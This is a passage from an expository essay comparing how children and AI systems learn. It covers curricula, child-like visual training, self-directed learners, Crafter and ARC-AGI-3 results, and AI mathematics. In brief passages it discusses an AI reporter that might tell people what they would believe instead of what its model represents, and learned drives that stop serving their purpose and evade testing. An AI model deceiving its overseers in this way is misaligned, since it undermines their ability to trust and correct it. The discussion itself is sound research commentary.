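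This is close to what Guerin found missing in machines, the reuse of old skills for new purposes. When HERAKLES compiles a skill, it does roughly the reverse, making the skill easier to carry out but harder to take apart. A machine that did both could practise a skill until it was quick, then recover its parts when the skill needed to change. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued in 1993 that the neural networks of the time could not recover the parts of a skill in this way. Tinker and colleagues' robots did this in part, as they came to represent an action separately from an object's colour, but they learned to do so through continued training rather than by reorganising a skill they had mastered.

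### Goals that outlive their concepts

New concepts can leave a learner unsure what her old goals mean. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for machines. An agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer refer to anything definite, and the agent has to settle what the goal means before it can plan.

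Piaget found, for example, that young children usually think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one if the liquid stands higher in it. Suppose a girl of 4 wants the glass with more juice. At 8, she represents height and volume separately. The thin glass holds 150 millilitres of juice, 10 centimetres deep, and the wide one holds 250 millilitres, 6 centimetres deep. Her old goal doesn't specify which glass she should now want, because she formed it when she treated height and volume as the same thing.

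De Blanc's approach looks for a translation between the two models that preserves, as far as possible, what they predict about the effects of actions. The agent can then carry its values across. If T(s | s′) is how strongly the new state s′ matches the old state s, the new value is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s T(s \mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

At 4, the girl expected "more" juice to last for more sips. The wide glass now fits that prediction better, so the translation might match it to "more" with weight 0.9 and to "less" with weight 0.1. If "more" was worth 1 and "less" 0, the wide glass is worth 0.9. If the thin glass has the opposite weights, it is worth 0.1, so she should choose the wide one.

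This works because one of the new concepts shares a prediction with her old one. If two new concepts preserve the old predictions equally well, the method gives no basis for choosing between them. It can also preserve the wrong thing. If the girl had wanted the tall glass because she liked how it looked, a translation based on sips would change her goal.

Later researchers have mostly tried to connect a goal to something more stable than a single model of the world. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares considers using examples, labelled by how their carbon atoms are arranged, to train a machine to make diamond. If the machine later models the world as smaller particles, it has to work out which patterns of particles are carbon atoms. The examples help, but more than one pattern may fit them.

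In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu proposed training a second part of an AI system to answer people's questions about what its model represents. People could then keep stating their goals in their own terms. But this part might learn to give the answers a person would believe instead of translating what the model represents, and the two approaches would score equally well on every question people could check. The researchers did not find a method that worked in all the cases they considered.

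A learner could also keep the experiences from which it formed a concept. Guerin notes that a machine can't revise knowledge that engineers wrote in by hand, because it has no record of what that knowledge was based on. Goals written in by hand raise the same difficulty. A girl who remembers finishing the thin glass first has a reason to decide that volume was what she wanted, and a machine would need a comparable record to revise a goal in this way.

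## What sets the order of learning

Most of the machines that built concepts in stages followed an order their designers had chosen. A child's order of learning is set partly by her body, which grows on a timetable she doesn't control and limits what she can see and do at each age. Within those limits, she chooses much of what she practises, and adults choose some of it for her. Researchers have tried each of these sources of order in machines, and the child-like order has not always worked best.

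### Growing into a harder problem

A newborn sees a blurred world with little colour and weak contrast. A blurred view of a dog keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur. A learner who starts with such views may come to recognise things by their overall shape and keep doing so once she can see fine detail.

Limited movement could also simplify learning. Dupoux and colleagues mention an old idea that a young baby's muscles tend to work together, which leaves fewer separate movements to explore. Suppose each of ten joints can bend, straighten or stay still. If they all move independently, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations at every moment. If the muscles move them in two groups, there are nine. The baby can learn what those nine do, and learn to move the joints separately later. This example shows that the baby has fewer combinations to explore, but not that a baby with freer limbs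 would learn any worse.

Children born with cataracts provide some evidence about vision. They start to see after surgery, when their eyes are more mature, and so miss the blurriest stage. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such children could tell faces apart by individual features but missed changes in how the features were arranged. The children also recognised grey pictures much less well than coloured ones. But the lack of clear sight early in life may have caused these problems by itself.

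### Starting small with language

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, argued that immaturity can help learning. He trained a small network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. The sentences, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", came from an artificial language. To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network had to remember "boys" while it read "who chase dogs".

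The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. It might match "boys" with the right verb at the far end of a sentence, then get the verb wrong for a noun right beside it. It succeeded when he introduced complex sentences gradually. In a separate experiment, he gave the network the full language throughout but regularly wiped its memory of earlier words, and made the wipes less frequent over time:

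| Phase | First experiment: simple and complex sentences | Second experiment: words between memory wipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 and 0 | 3–4 |
| 2 | 7,500 and 2,500 | 4–5 |
| 3 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5–6 |
| 4 | 2,500 and 7,500 | 6–7 |
| 5 | 0 and 10,000 | No wipes |

Elman thought the second experiment was more like childhood, because children hear adult grammar from the beginning while their memory grows. The first phase took longer with limited memory (12 passes through the sentences instead of 5), but the final result was just as good.

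His explanation was that a short memory works as a filter. A network that can hold only three or four words in memory can learn only from simple sentences and fragments, so it first learns to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. It can then use these distinctions to process longer sentences. The early steps matter because this kind of network changes gradually and keeps no record of past examples, so a bad solution is hard to correct.

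For the same reason, starting small can prevent a network from learning a task. Suppose a network must output yes only when exactly one of two lights is on. If the trainer holds back the case where both are on, the rule "yes if any light is on" fits all the examples so far. When the missing case is added later, the network typically can't unlearn that rule.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the benefit Elman found from starting with simple sentences and could not. They trained 240 networks on six similar languages. Half the networks started with simple sentences, and half trained from the start on a mixture with 75% complex sentences. The networks trained on the mixture did better overall, and starting simple did not do better in any of the languages.

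Some of their languages also had rules about meaning. For example, only a person could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. The words inside a clause then gave clues about the noun the clause described, as they do in English. The advantage of starting with the full mixture grew as clauses followed these rules more consistently.

Rohde and Plaut think such networks learn links between nearby words first, so training can include long sentences from the start. A network trained first on only simple sentences may also develop representations that it later has to rebuild. Starting small helped significantly only in an extreme case, where every sentence was complex and the inner clauses were unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

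When they also tried training settings close to Elman's, all the networks did far worse, though the ones that started with the full mixture still did better. Elman's network may therefore have failed because of how he trained it, not because the full language was too hard for an "adult" network. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, found that limited memory was also unnecessary and became a hindrance as the languages grew more like English. Large language models have since learned grammar without starting on simple sentences, so a network evidently doesn't need to start small. A short memory may still help children, who learn from much less language.

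### Images in the order a child sees them

The idea has worked better in vision. Image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, among answers that name either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96, and networks typically between 0.2 and 0.4.

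Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training images. In one version, each pass through the images stood for two months of life. The amount of blur, in pixels, was

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

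where w is the width of the image and x is sharpness of sight, with 1 for normal adult vision. For an image 224 pixels wide, the blur is about 9 pixels at a sharpness of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at adult sharpness. The researchers also faded the colours and removed the faintest patterns of light and dark, and they reduced both effects as the simulated child grew.

With 1.5 million training images, a network trained only on clear images had a shape bias of 0.34 and recognised 63.0% of ordinary test images. Child-like training, with settings chosen to favour accuracy, raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. Other settings raised the shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The most extreme version reached a shape bias of 0.90, about the level of a 4-year-old.

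Lu and colleagues then let only some aspects of vision develop during training:

| What developed | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Blur, which most earlier studies focused on, made little difference by itself. The researchers explain that the strong patterns in an image mostly carry the outlines of objects, while the faint ones mostly carry texture. Each result comes from a single network, but the difference between the effects of contrast and blur is large.

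The child-like networks were also less affected by noise, bad weather and deliberate attempts to fool them. In a test of shapes hidden in natural scenes, the most shape-biased version found 36%, compared with 9% for an ordinary network and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger general model that Google has since replaced. Even 36% is a poor score, because people find these shapes easily.

The order itself seems to matter. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, the network saw the same kinds of degraded image but relied less on shape. This doesn't show that a baby's timetable is the best, because although measurements determined how each ability grew, the researchers chose the strength of the early contrast limit and the speed of ageing by trying many settings.

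Designers disagree about what a child-like timetable is. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) halves the blur at each stage and makes each stage longer than the last, while Cai and colleagues make the early stages the longest. Both papers cite the rapid improvement of infant sight as their reason.

Cai and colleagues trained networks on unlabelled videos of objects. To test the effect of order, they changed only the colour during training and measured each network's error on damaged images. The error was 84.8 for networks that went from grey to colour, 87.3 for those that saw the stages in shuffled order, 90.8 for those trained in full colour throughout, and 94.1 for those that went from colour to grey. Combining the colour and blur timetables with a rule that the network should represent neighbouring video frames similarly lowered the error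 to 72.0.

They then trained four types of network on about 35,000 frames from one child's head camera, using the child-like stages for the first 30% of training and ordinary training for the rest. All four recognised objects from the child's own surroundings better than with ordinary training alone, by 0.5 to 8.1 points, and better than with shuffled stages. But ordinary training was better for two of the four on a standard collection of photographs. It was also clearly better for one network on silhouettes, by 54% to 41%, although silhouettes have no texture and should suit a learner that relies on shape. Child-like training seems worth trying when a system has to cope with damaged images, but it is not a general improvement.

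### Children who plan their own practice

Growth limits what a child can learn from, but she still has to decide what to work on. In *Children Spontaneously Design Curricula to Tackle Challenging Tasks*, Dahmani, Yiu and Gopnik (2025) studied children aged 5 to 7 who had failed a level of a computer game on their first try. The children could win a sticker by beating that level within ten more rounds, and before each round they chose whether to play it or a different level.

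Of the 22 children in the first study, 16 began with an easier level. They tended to move up after doing well, and to stay put or move down after doing badly. This rule is simpler than following learning progress, because it depends on how well the child has just done, not on how fast she is improving. The children almost never chose a level harder than the target, which would not have earned a sticker.

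The second study tested whether their plans worked. The game was to cross a river by hopping between logs. The target level had five rows of logs, and the easier levels had one or three. The researchers randomly assigned children either to choose their own levels or to stay on the target:

| | Chose their levels | Stayed on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the target | 11 of 14 (79%) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
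| Average number of rounds | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Average gain on the target | 3 points | 36 points |

The gain is the change in how much of the target level a child completed between the first and last attempts. The researchers found only this difference to be significant. If the two methods were equally good, at least three of the four failures would still fall in the first group by chance about one time in five. The gain is also hard to interpret, because 11 of 14 children finished the level but the average gain was only 3 points. Either most of the 11 had nearly finished it on their first attempt, or the other three must have got much worse.

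The experiment therefore gives no sign that the children's plans helped, and some evidence that they slowed learning. One likely reason is that children who chose their own levels spent only about 54% of their attempts on the target. Another is that children could learn from failed attempts, since a child who fell in at the fourth row had practised three rows on the way. Easier tasks should help more when a learner would otherwise fail without learning anything, as an agent does if it tries to make a stone pickaxe before it can collect wood.

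Adults played a more complicated maze game. Everyone who stayed on the target level beat it, in 3.5 rounds on average. Of those who chose their levels, 70% beat it, in an average of 6.8 rounds, but they could explain the game's rules better afterwards. Dahmani and colleagues suggest that varied practice might help more with complicated rules, or prepare people better for a new game, but they did not test either idea. They also did not give one child's sequence of levels to another child, which would have separated the effect of the sequence from the effect of choosing it.

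### A design that takes over the engineer's job

Engineers decide what most AI systems learn from and in what order. Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that would make these decisions itself. They call its parts System A, System B and System M.

System A learns by observing. Infants can tell individual monkeys' faces apart at 6 months, but by 9 months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability, without anyone training them. Language models also learn this way during pretraining. System A can find general patterns in enormous amounts of data, but it can't decide what data to get next. It also struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence, because it never intervenes.

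System B learns by acting. Babies roll, crawl and wobble before they walk, and at first they don't try to copy how adults walk. Reinforcement learning also works this way, but usually needs a great many attempts. Dupoux and colleagues argue that Systems A and B can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A's predictions let B plan instead of trying everything, and A's prediction errors can serve as a curiosity reward for B. B can get A better data by turning the head or picking up an object.

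System M switches between them by connecting or disconnecting the other parts and turning their learning on or off. It does this in response to a few simple signals, such as the size of A's prediction errors, how uncertain the machine is, whether someone is looking straight at the machine, or whether its battery is low. System M doesn't process images or control muscles itself.

Suppose a robot keeps failing to open a box, and a person then looks at the robot and opens the box. System M could stop B's attempts, point the camera at the person's hands and have A learn from what it sees. Later, with the motors off, M could replay the event and let B practise inside A's world model before the robot tries the real box again. Poli's curious networks had only a very small part of this control, a rule for when to leave a task.

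System M's rules for when to explore, plan or act would be fixed from the start of the machine's life, as if set by evolution. Dupoux and colleagues concede that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They reply that a fixed rule, such as attending to someone who is teaching, can still let a learner pick up any number of new methods.

### One life, one data point

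The parts depend on each other, so it is hard to get them started. A needs the data that B collects, B needs A's picture of the world to act sensibly, and M needs meaningful error signals from both. The proposed solution is to imitate evolution with two loops. The inner loop is a single life:

$$(A_{i+1},\,B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M,\,A_i,\,B_i,\,\text{Env})$$

At each step i, A and B change through contact with the environment, under the control of M. The outer loop chooses φ, the starting settings, which play the part of genes. They determine the first versions of A and B and the fixed rules of M. After K steps, a formula written by the engineers scores the whole life, and the outer loop looks for the settings with the best score:

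$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\;B_0{:}B_K)$$

Within a life, the robot can learn from every fall. The outer loop gets only one data point from each life, the score that its starting settings led to, and this doesn't show which of the settings was responsible. Dupoux and colleagues expect the outer loop to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of experiences.

Simulating a million lives of five years each would take 5,000 years on one simulator running a thousand times faster than real time, or one year on 5,000 such simulators. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple, predictable worlds and gradually making them more varied, so the simulated evolution would also have a curriculum.

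In principle, this design could combine all the sources of order. The starting settings could include a timetable of growth, such as early blur, if lives that began this way scored better. System M would make the learner's choices. Engineers would still define the score and build the environments, but they would no longer plan the lessons. The outer loop, rather than the engineers, would also determine how much to build into the learner.

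Nobody has built such a machine. Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a blueprint, and in March 2026 they thought fully autonomous learners with broad abilities were probably decades away. Separate programs already do parts of System M's job, such as choosing which examples to learn from or when to plan ahead. But no experiment has shown that a system combining these functions would learn better than one whose training was planned by engineers.

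### Do deployed models learn nothing?

The case for the design rests partly on the claim that today's models learn "essentially *nothing*" once engineers have deployed them. That is true of a model's parameters in ordinary use, but some AI systems in 2026 can still learn in other ways. The agents on the simulated island, for example, gained skills through their written notes, although the model behind them never changed.

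Written memory has limits that a child's learning doesn't. The model has to reread a note each time it uses it, and its fixed parameters limit how well it can use the note. Notes work better for facts and methods that fit into words, such as how to make cubes from a rock, than for skills like balance, which a child improves through thousands of small corrections that she couldn't describe.

Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that some systems adapt during use, including language models that retrain briefly on the problem they are given and robots that correct their behaviour while operating. They consider these minor variations on a rigid system compared with a child learning a whole language. The comparison of scale is fair, but it is a weaker claim than saying that deployed systems don't learn.

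### Drives that lose their purpose

A machine that chose what to learn would be harder to control. Engineers can test a fixed model before they release it, but a model that keeps learning may later behave in ways the tests did not cover. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people should be able to audit System M and to restrict or override it. System M's fixed rules might make it easier to inspect than the rest of the machine, but an inspector who understood every rule still would not know what Systems A and B would learn in a new environment.

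The machine's internal drives could also fail to serve their purpose. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but day to day they follow other drives, such as exploration and play. These drives served reproduction well enough in the conditions where they evolved, but can lead to addiction or self-harm in others. The outer loop would likewise select drives that earned high scores in simulated worlds, and these might not work as intended elsewhere. A harmless example is an agent that is rewarded for prediction error so that it will learn, but gets stuck in front of a noisy television.

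Dupoux and colleagues add that people may trust a machine too much, or become attached to it, if it seems to grow up like a child. Some of the signals that reach System M might also work much like pain or fear in animals. It would then be an open question whether the machine's welfare mattered, and the outer loop would run millions of such lives.

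## Children and machines compared on the same tasks

It is hard to judge whether children learn in a better way than machines when the two do different tasks. A few researchers have therefore put children and artificial learners in the same virtual world, given them the same controls and recorded what each tried.

### Mazes and a virtual block machine

Eliza Kosoy and colleagues at Berkeley and DeepMind began with mazes, as VentureBeat's *DeepMind compares the way children and AI explore* (2020) describes. Children moved through a maze on a screen, using a controller with the same four actions that an artificial agent would have. They first explored freely, then looked for a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout. The researchers compared the children's choices with depth-first search, a rule that follows one path to a dead end and then goes back to the last path not yet tried. The choices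 fitted this rule 89.6% of the time in free exploration and 96.0% of the time when the children were looking for the gummy. The children who explored most found the gummy in 66 steps on average, while those who explored least took 95.

The match with the rule is less impressive than it sounds, because in a corridor the rule only requires a player to keep going. AIhub's *Exploring exploration* (2020), the researchers' own account, points out that infants explore more after a surprise, such as a toy that seems to float, while a search that follows the rule does not. Kosoy and colleagues also noted that children seemed to look ahead, while many reinforcement learning agents find a new area by chance and then earn reward for going back until it stops being new.

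In 2022, Kosoy and another team gave children and learning algorithms a virtual version of the block machine, again with either a single-block rule or a combination rule. The children's experiments differed significantly from those that would have gained the most information. Both studies used small worlds with few possible actions, so they are little guide to how a child or an agent would act with many options.

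### Twenty minutes in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, used a much richer world, the game Crafter, where HERAKLES learned to make tools. Players also have to find food and water and fight off monsters. The researchers counted steps such as drinking or making a pickaxe as achievements, but the game did not mark or reward them. A player who dies starts again in a new world with no items.

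The analysis included 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults. They watched a short video about the controller and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no score. Children took just over 1,300 actions on average and adults just over 2,700. The artificial agents learned from scratch for a million steps each, which is about 770 times as many actions as a child took. There were 13 agents of each type:

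| Agent | What it earned reward for |
|---|---|
| Reward | Reaching each achievement for the first time in a life, and staying healthy |
| NovelD | Crossing from familiar situations into new ones |
| APT | Spreading its visits over as many different situations as possible |
| Random | Nothing, since it picked its actions by chance |

Lidayan and colleagues scored players on how much of the map they covered and how many achievements they reached, in an average life and overall. They also scored breadth (how completely a player worked through easier achievements before harder ones) and depth (how far along a chain of achievements the player got).

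Adults beat the two curious agents, NovelD and APT, on every score, and beat the children on every score except breadth. Children did better than APT on everything except breadth, but NovelD matched the children on everything except the map. The Reward agents reached more achievements per life than the children and about as many as the adults, which is expected because they had trained for nearly this goal.

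Children and curious machines therefore performed almost equally well, but Lidayan, Du and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, reports that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. The children had the advantage of everyday experience, since a 9-year-old already knows what trees, axes and hunger are. Although 77% of them had also played Minecraft, that made little difference to their scores. The agents had a smaller advantage, because the program labelled everything on the screen, so they didn't have to recognise a tree from its pixels.

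The researchers also sampled the agents' games evenly across training, including early games, when the agents still made many moves at random. The agents' scores therefore reflect how they explored while learning, not how well they could play at the end.

### Did players seek variety, information or control?

Lidayan and colleagues then measured how far each player's behaviour had achieved three things that might motivate exploration. Entropy, the measure of variety from the potion game, here depended on how evenly a player spread her time across situations. For empowerment, the researchers used the results a player had seen to calculate her control in each situation, then added up these values.

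For information gain, they used a simple count instead of working out how a player's beliefs changed. The Nth time a player tries the same action in the same situation, she gains

$$\log_2(1+N) - \log_2 N$$

The first try counts for 1 bit, the second for 0.58 and the tenth for 0.14. In effect, this measures how new an attempt is. A player who swings at the water, the grass and the sand in turn scores well, even if the swings have no effect.

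Adults who scored higher on entropy, empowerment or information gain also tended to reach more achievements. For children, this held only for entropy and empowerment. The researchers suggest that children try many actions that do nothing because they have a poorer sense of what is likely to work. Children did about as well as adults on information gain and breadth, which fits Gopnik's view of childhood as a time of wide search, but this did not take them as far in 20 minutes. The link between information gain and achievements is uncertain even for adults, since it did not appear in the preprint.

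These correlations are weak evidence that people were seeking variety or control. The researchers defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so every new material or tool creates new situations. A player who unlocks many achievements, for whatever reason, will pass through more situations, which tends to raise her entropy and adds terms to the sum for empowerment. To show that people want control, an experiment would have to offer them a choice between more control and something else they might want, such as more variety.

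The agents' results are easier to interpret. APT was rewarded for entropy, yet it achieved less entropy than the other trained agents. Its reward depended on everything it received from the game, while the researchers measured only what a player could directly affect. APT may have earned reward for differences that didn't matter, such as the positions of distant trees, as the earlier agent did with the television. An engineer who wants an agent to explore like a person therefore has to decide which differences matter, and that depends on the agent's concepts.

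Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety early on and for control later. Nobody knows yet whether this would help in Crafter, because calculating empowerment took too much computation for them to train an agent on it.

### "I need meat!"

Some players talked to themselves, children at about 16 words a minute and adults at about 8. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model, to pick out remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", or a question, such as "Can I go in water?" About one remark in eight was a question in both groups, but 21% of the children's remarks expressed a goal, compared with 10% of the adults'.

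Children who devoted more of their talk to goals also reached more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.80. Only 10 children made the five or more remarks needed for the analysis, so the data are compatible with any true correlation from about 0.34 to 0.95. The researchers also looked at several other relationships without correcting for the number of tests. Achievements could also lead to more talk about goals, since a child who has just made a table has more things to aim for than one who keeps being killed by zombies. One child's goal, quoted in the preprint, was to "figure out what happens when i die", which is reasonable exploration but would lower her number of achievements per life.

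The study is most useful for showing that such comparisons are possible. It provides little evidence about the preschoolers whose play inspired so many of these ideas, because most of the children under 8 found the game too hard and the researchers left them out. The researchers also postponed comparing children with agents that set their own goals.

### Games that don't explain themselves

None of the Crafter agents was trained on human writing. The leading models of 2026 were trained on a great deal of text about games, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether they can learn new ones. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. The designers restrict the games to "core knowledge", an idea from Spelke's work with infants, so that nobody has an advantage from knowing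 a language or a culture.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level, the benchmark compares the model with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. No model can score more than 100%, and later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking before it moves doesn't affect its score.

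When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all 135 games, and every leading model scored below 1%. The organisers planned to stop a model after about five times the human number of actions, when a success would still earn 4%. Scores below 1% therefore mean the models mostly failed to finish the games, rather than just finishing slowly.

The foundation read through 160 games by two models to find out why. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should line up the container before pouring. Models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 took a puzzle about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result. Prior knowledge was a handicap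 here, as it was for the adults who expected single blocks to work the machine.

In April, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues wrote that for a language model facing a game it had not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure", as Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports. That was a fair description for about three months:

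| When (2026) | Model | Standard test | With the model's reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

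The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The large gaps between the last two columns are mostly due to memory. In the standard test, a model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it may lose the reasoning behind them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI raised its model's score about fivefold by keeping that reasoning and summarising old material instead of discarding it. A child figuring out a toy doesn't forget her reasoning after each push, so the last column seems the fairer comparison with people.

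ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning. This is close to what a learner has to do to build a model of an unfamiliar world, although GPT-6 Astra presumably drew on ideas about rules and notation from its training.

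The skill may not be completely general. The format was public from March, so developers could have trained later models on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Opus 5 did on it in July. In a game built from common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that kind of game. The much higher scores in the autumn came from other models, so these Witness results don't show how general their skill is.

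ARC-AGI-3 also tests less of what children do than Crafter does. Each of its games has a set goal for the player to discover, whereas a player in Crafter has to choose her own goals, such as digging for coal, looking for the edge of the map or finding out what happens when she dies.

### What a recording leaves out

Researchers can also train a machine on what a child saw and heard. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months and covering about 1% of his waking hours. The network learned to match what the camera recorded to the words people were saying. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time. When the researchers scrambled which words went with which pictures during training,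 it scored 27%, barely above chance.

A neural network with no goals, body or curiosity can pick up the meanings of some words from a small part of one child's experience. But the test pictures came from the same recordings it had learned from. On clean photographs of objects, the network was right only 35% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Later collections cover many more hours and more children, and the First 1,000 Days project at Princeton has sought a much denser record of babies' lives at home. More data should help, though vision models trained on several hundred hours of BabyView recordings from a group of children still did worse than ones trained on pictures that people had selected.

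Models have done better on language. The BabyLM challenge limits entrants to 100 million words of text, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. In 2023, the best entries scored higher on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but this mostly failed, much as Rohde and Plaut would have expected. The successful models were often trained on the same text many times, which is not how children learn, and for 2025 the organisers set a limit of ten passes. They also added a track in which a model could interact with a teacher, which gives it a way to fill gaps in what it has learned.

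A network trained on video from a child's head camera can't choose what to look at. The camera turned when the child wanted to see something, and what he wanted to see depended on what he already knew. The network has different things left to learn, but it can't turn the camera towards them. If the child looked away from a cup because he had finished learning about it, the network loses that view too, even if it needs more footage of the cup.

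An experiment with kittens shows how much an animal's own movement can matter for learning. Held and Hein (1963) put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One could walk, and its movements carried the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to judge depth and to put out their paws when they approached a surface. Those that rode did not, but they caught up within days once they could move freely.

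Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a similar experiment with reinforcement learning agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One agent played Atari games, while an identical agent learned from the same experience in the same order but never chose an action. The second agent usually played far worse. It could misjudge the value of actions the first agent seldom took, and it couldn't correct those errors by trying the actions itself. Giving it some experience of its own reduced the problem considerably.

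This is good evidence that an agent learning to act should make some of its own choices. It doesn't show that those choices have to be curious or child-like, since the first agent was only pursuing points. It also applies less clearly to learning words or grammar, where a passive learner can do well.

### Does a machine need a childhood?

People who think machines don't need childlike development can point to AI's results in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, two of the field's most famous questions. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports two more results. Researchers using Gemini 4 Carbon proved the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's conjecture, that eight smaller copies are always enough to cover a convex solid, and Claude proved a conjecture about algebraic computation that Leslie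 Valiant had made in 1979. These systems learned from human text and then from tasks with rewards. They did not handle objects as infants do or pass through Piaget's stages, so a machine can reach very high ability without developing as a child does.

Few advocates of developmental learning would now claim otherwise. Their better arguments are about how much data a machine needs, how it handles novelty, and whether it can go beyond what people have written down.

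Gopnik has long argued that large models are best understood as a way of passing on human knowledge, like writing or libraries, while children discover new things about the world. In 2023, she, Eunice Yiu and Kosoy asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which resembles a compass more closely, and a round-bottomed teapot, which would work. Children aged 3 to 7 were better than the models of the time at picking the useful object. Since then, models have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and proved new theorems, so it is no longer accurate to draw a sharp line between models that pass on knowledge and children who discover it.

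The argument about data has held up better. A model trained on a trillion words has read 10,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. BabyLM shows that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but no model trained only on that much has approached the abilities of the leading ones. Once trained, however, a model can learn from little new experience. GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than most people to learn a new game. Whether the need for so much training data matters depends on the use. Engineers can collect trillions of words of text, but not a trillion examples of handling a new kind of object or caring for one particular patient.

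In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for AI that goes beyond the human record. They suggest that a system trained only on writings from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and that more reading from that time would not correct it. It would have to make predictions, act and see what happened. They want agents that learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions, with rewards based on those effects rather than on a person's opinion of the action. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 proofs by people and then produced 100 million more by trial and error, with a program to check them.

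The mathematical results of 2026 support Silver and Sutton at least as much as their opponents, because being rewarded for correct answers is a form of experience. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check answers quickly and with certainty. A learner testing how children respond to a new way of teaching has to wait months and may get an unclear answer. Silver and Sutton's agents also would not have to resemble children, since they could learn from experience without play, a timetable of growth or goals of their own.

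The remaining claim, which is closest to those of Sloman and of Chu and Schulz, is that a learner gains something by choosing its own problems. For a mathematician, this means asking a good question, and people posed all four of the problems above. According to Nakanune.ru, the physicist Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences objects that it is still unknown whether AI can formulate scientific problems by itself. The agents on the simulated island posed small problems for themselves, but that study could not separate the benefit of choosing problems from the benefit of practice. Faisal reports that the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 plans to release a successor in early 2027 that will require new ideas. This test may show whether models can invent solutions, but to find out whether they can invent worthwhile problems, researchers would have to let them choose what to work on and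 wait for the results.
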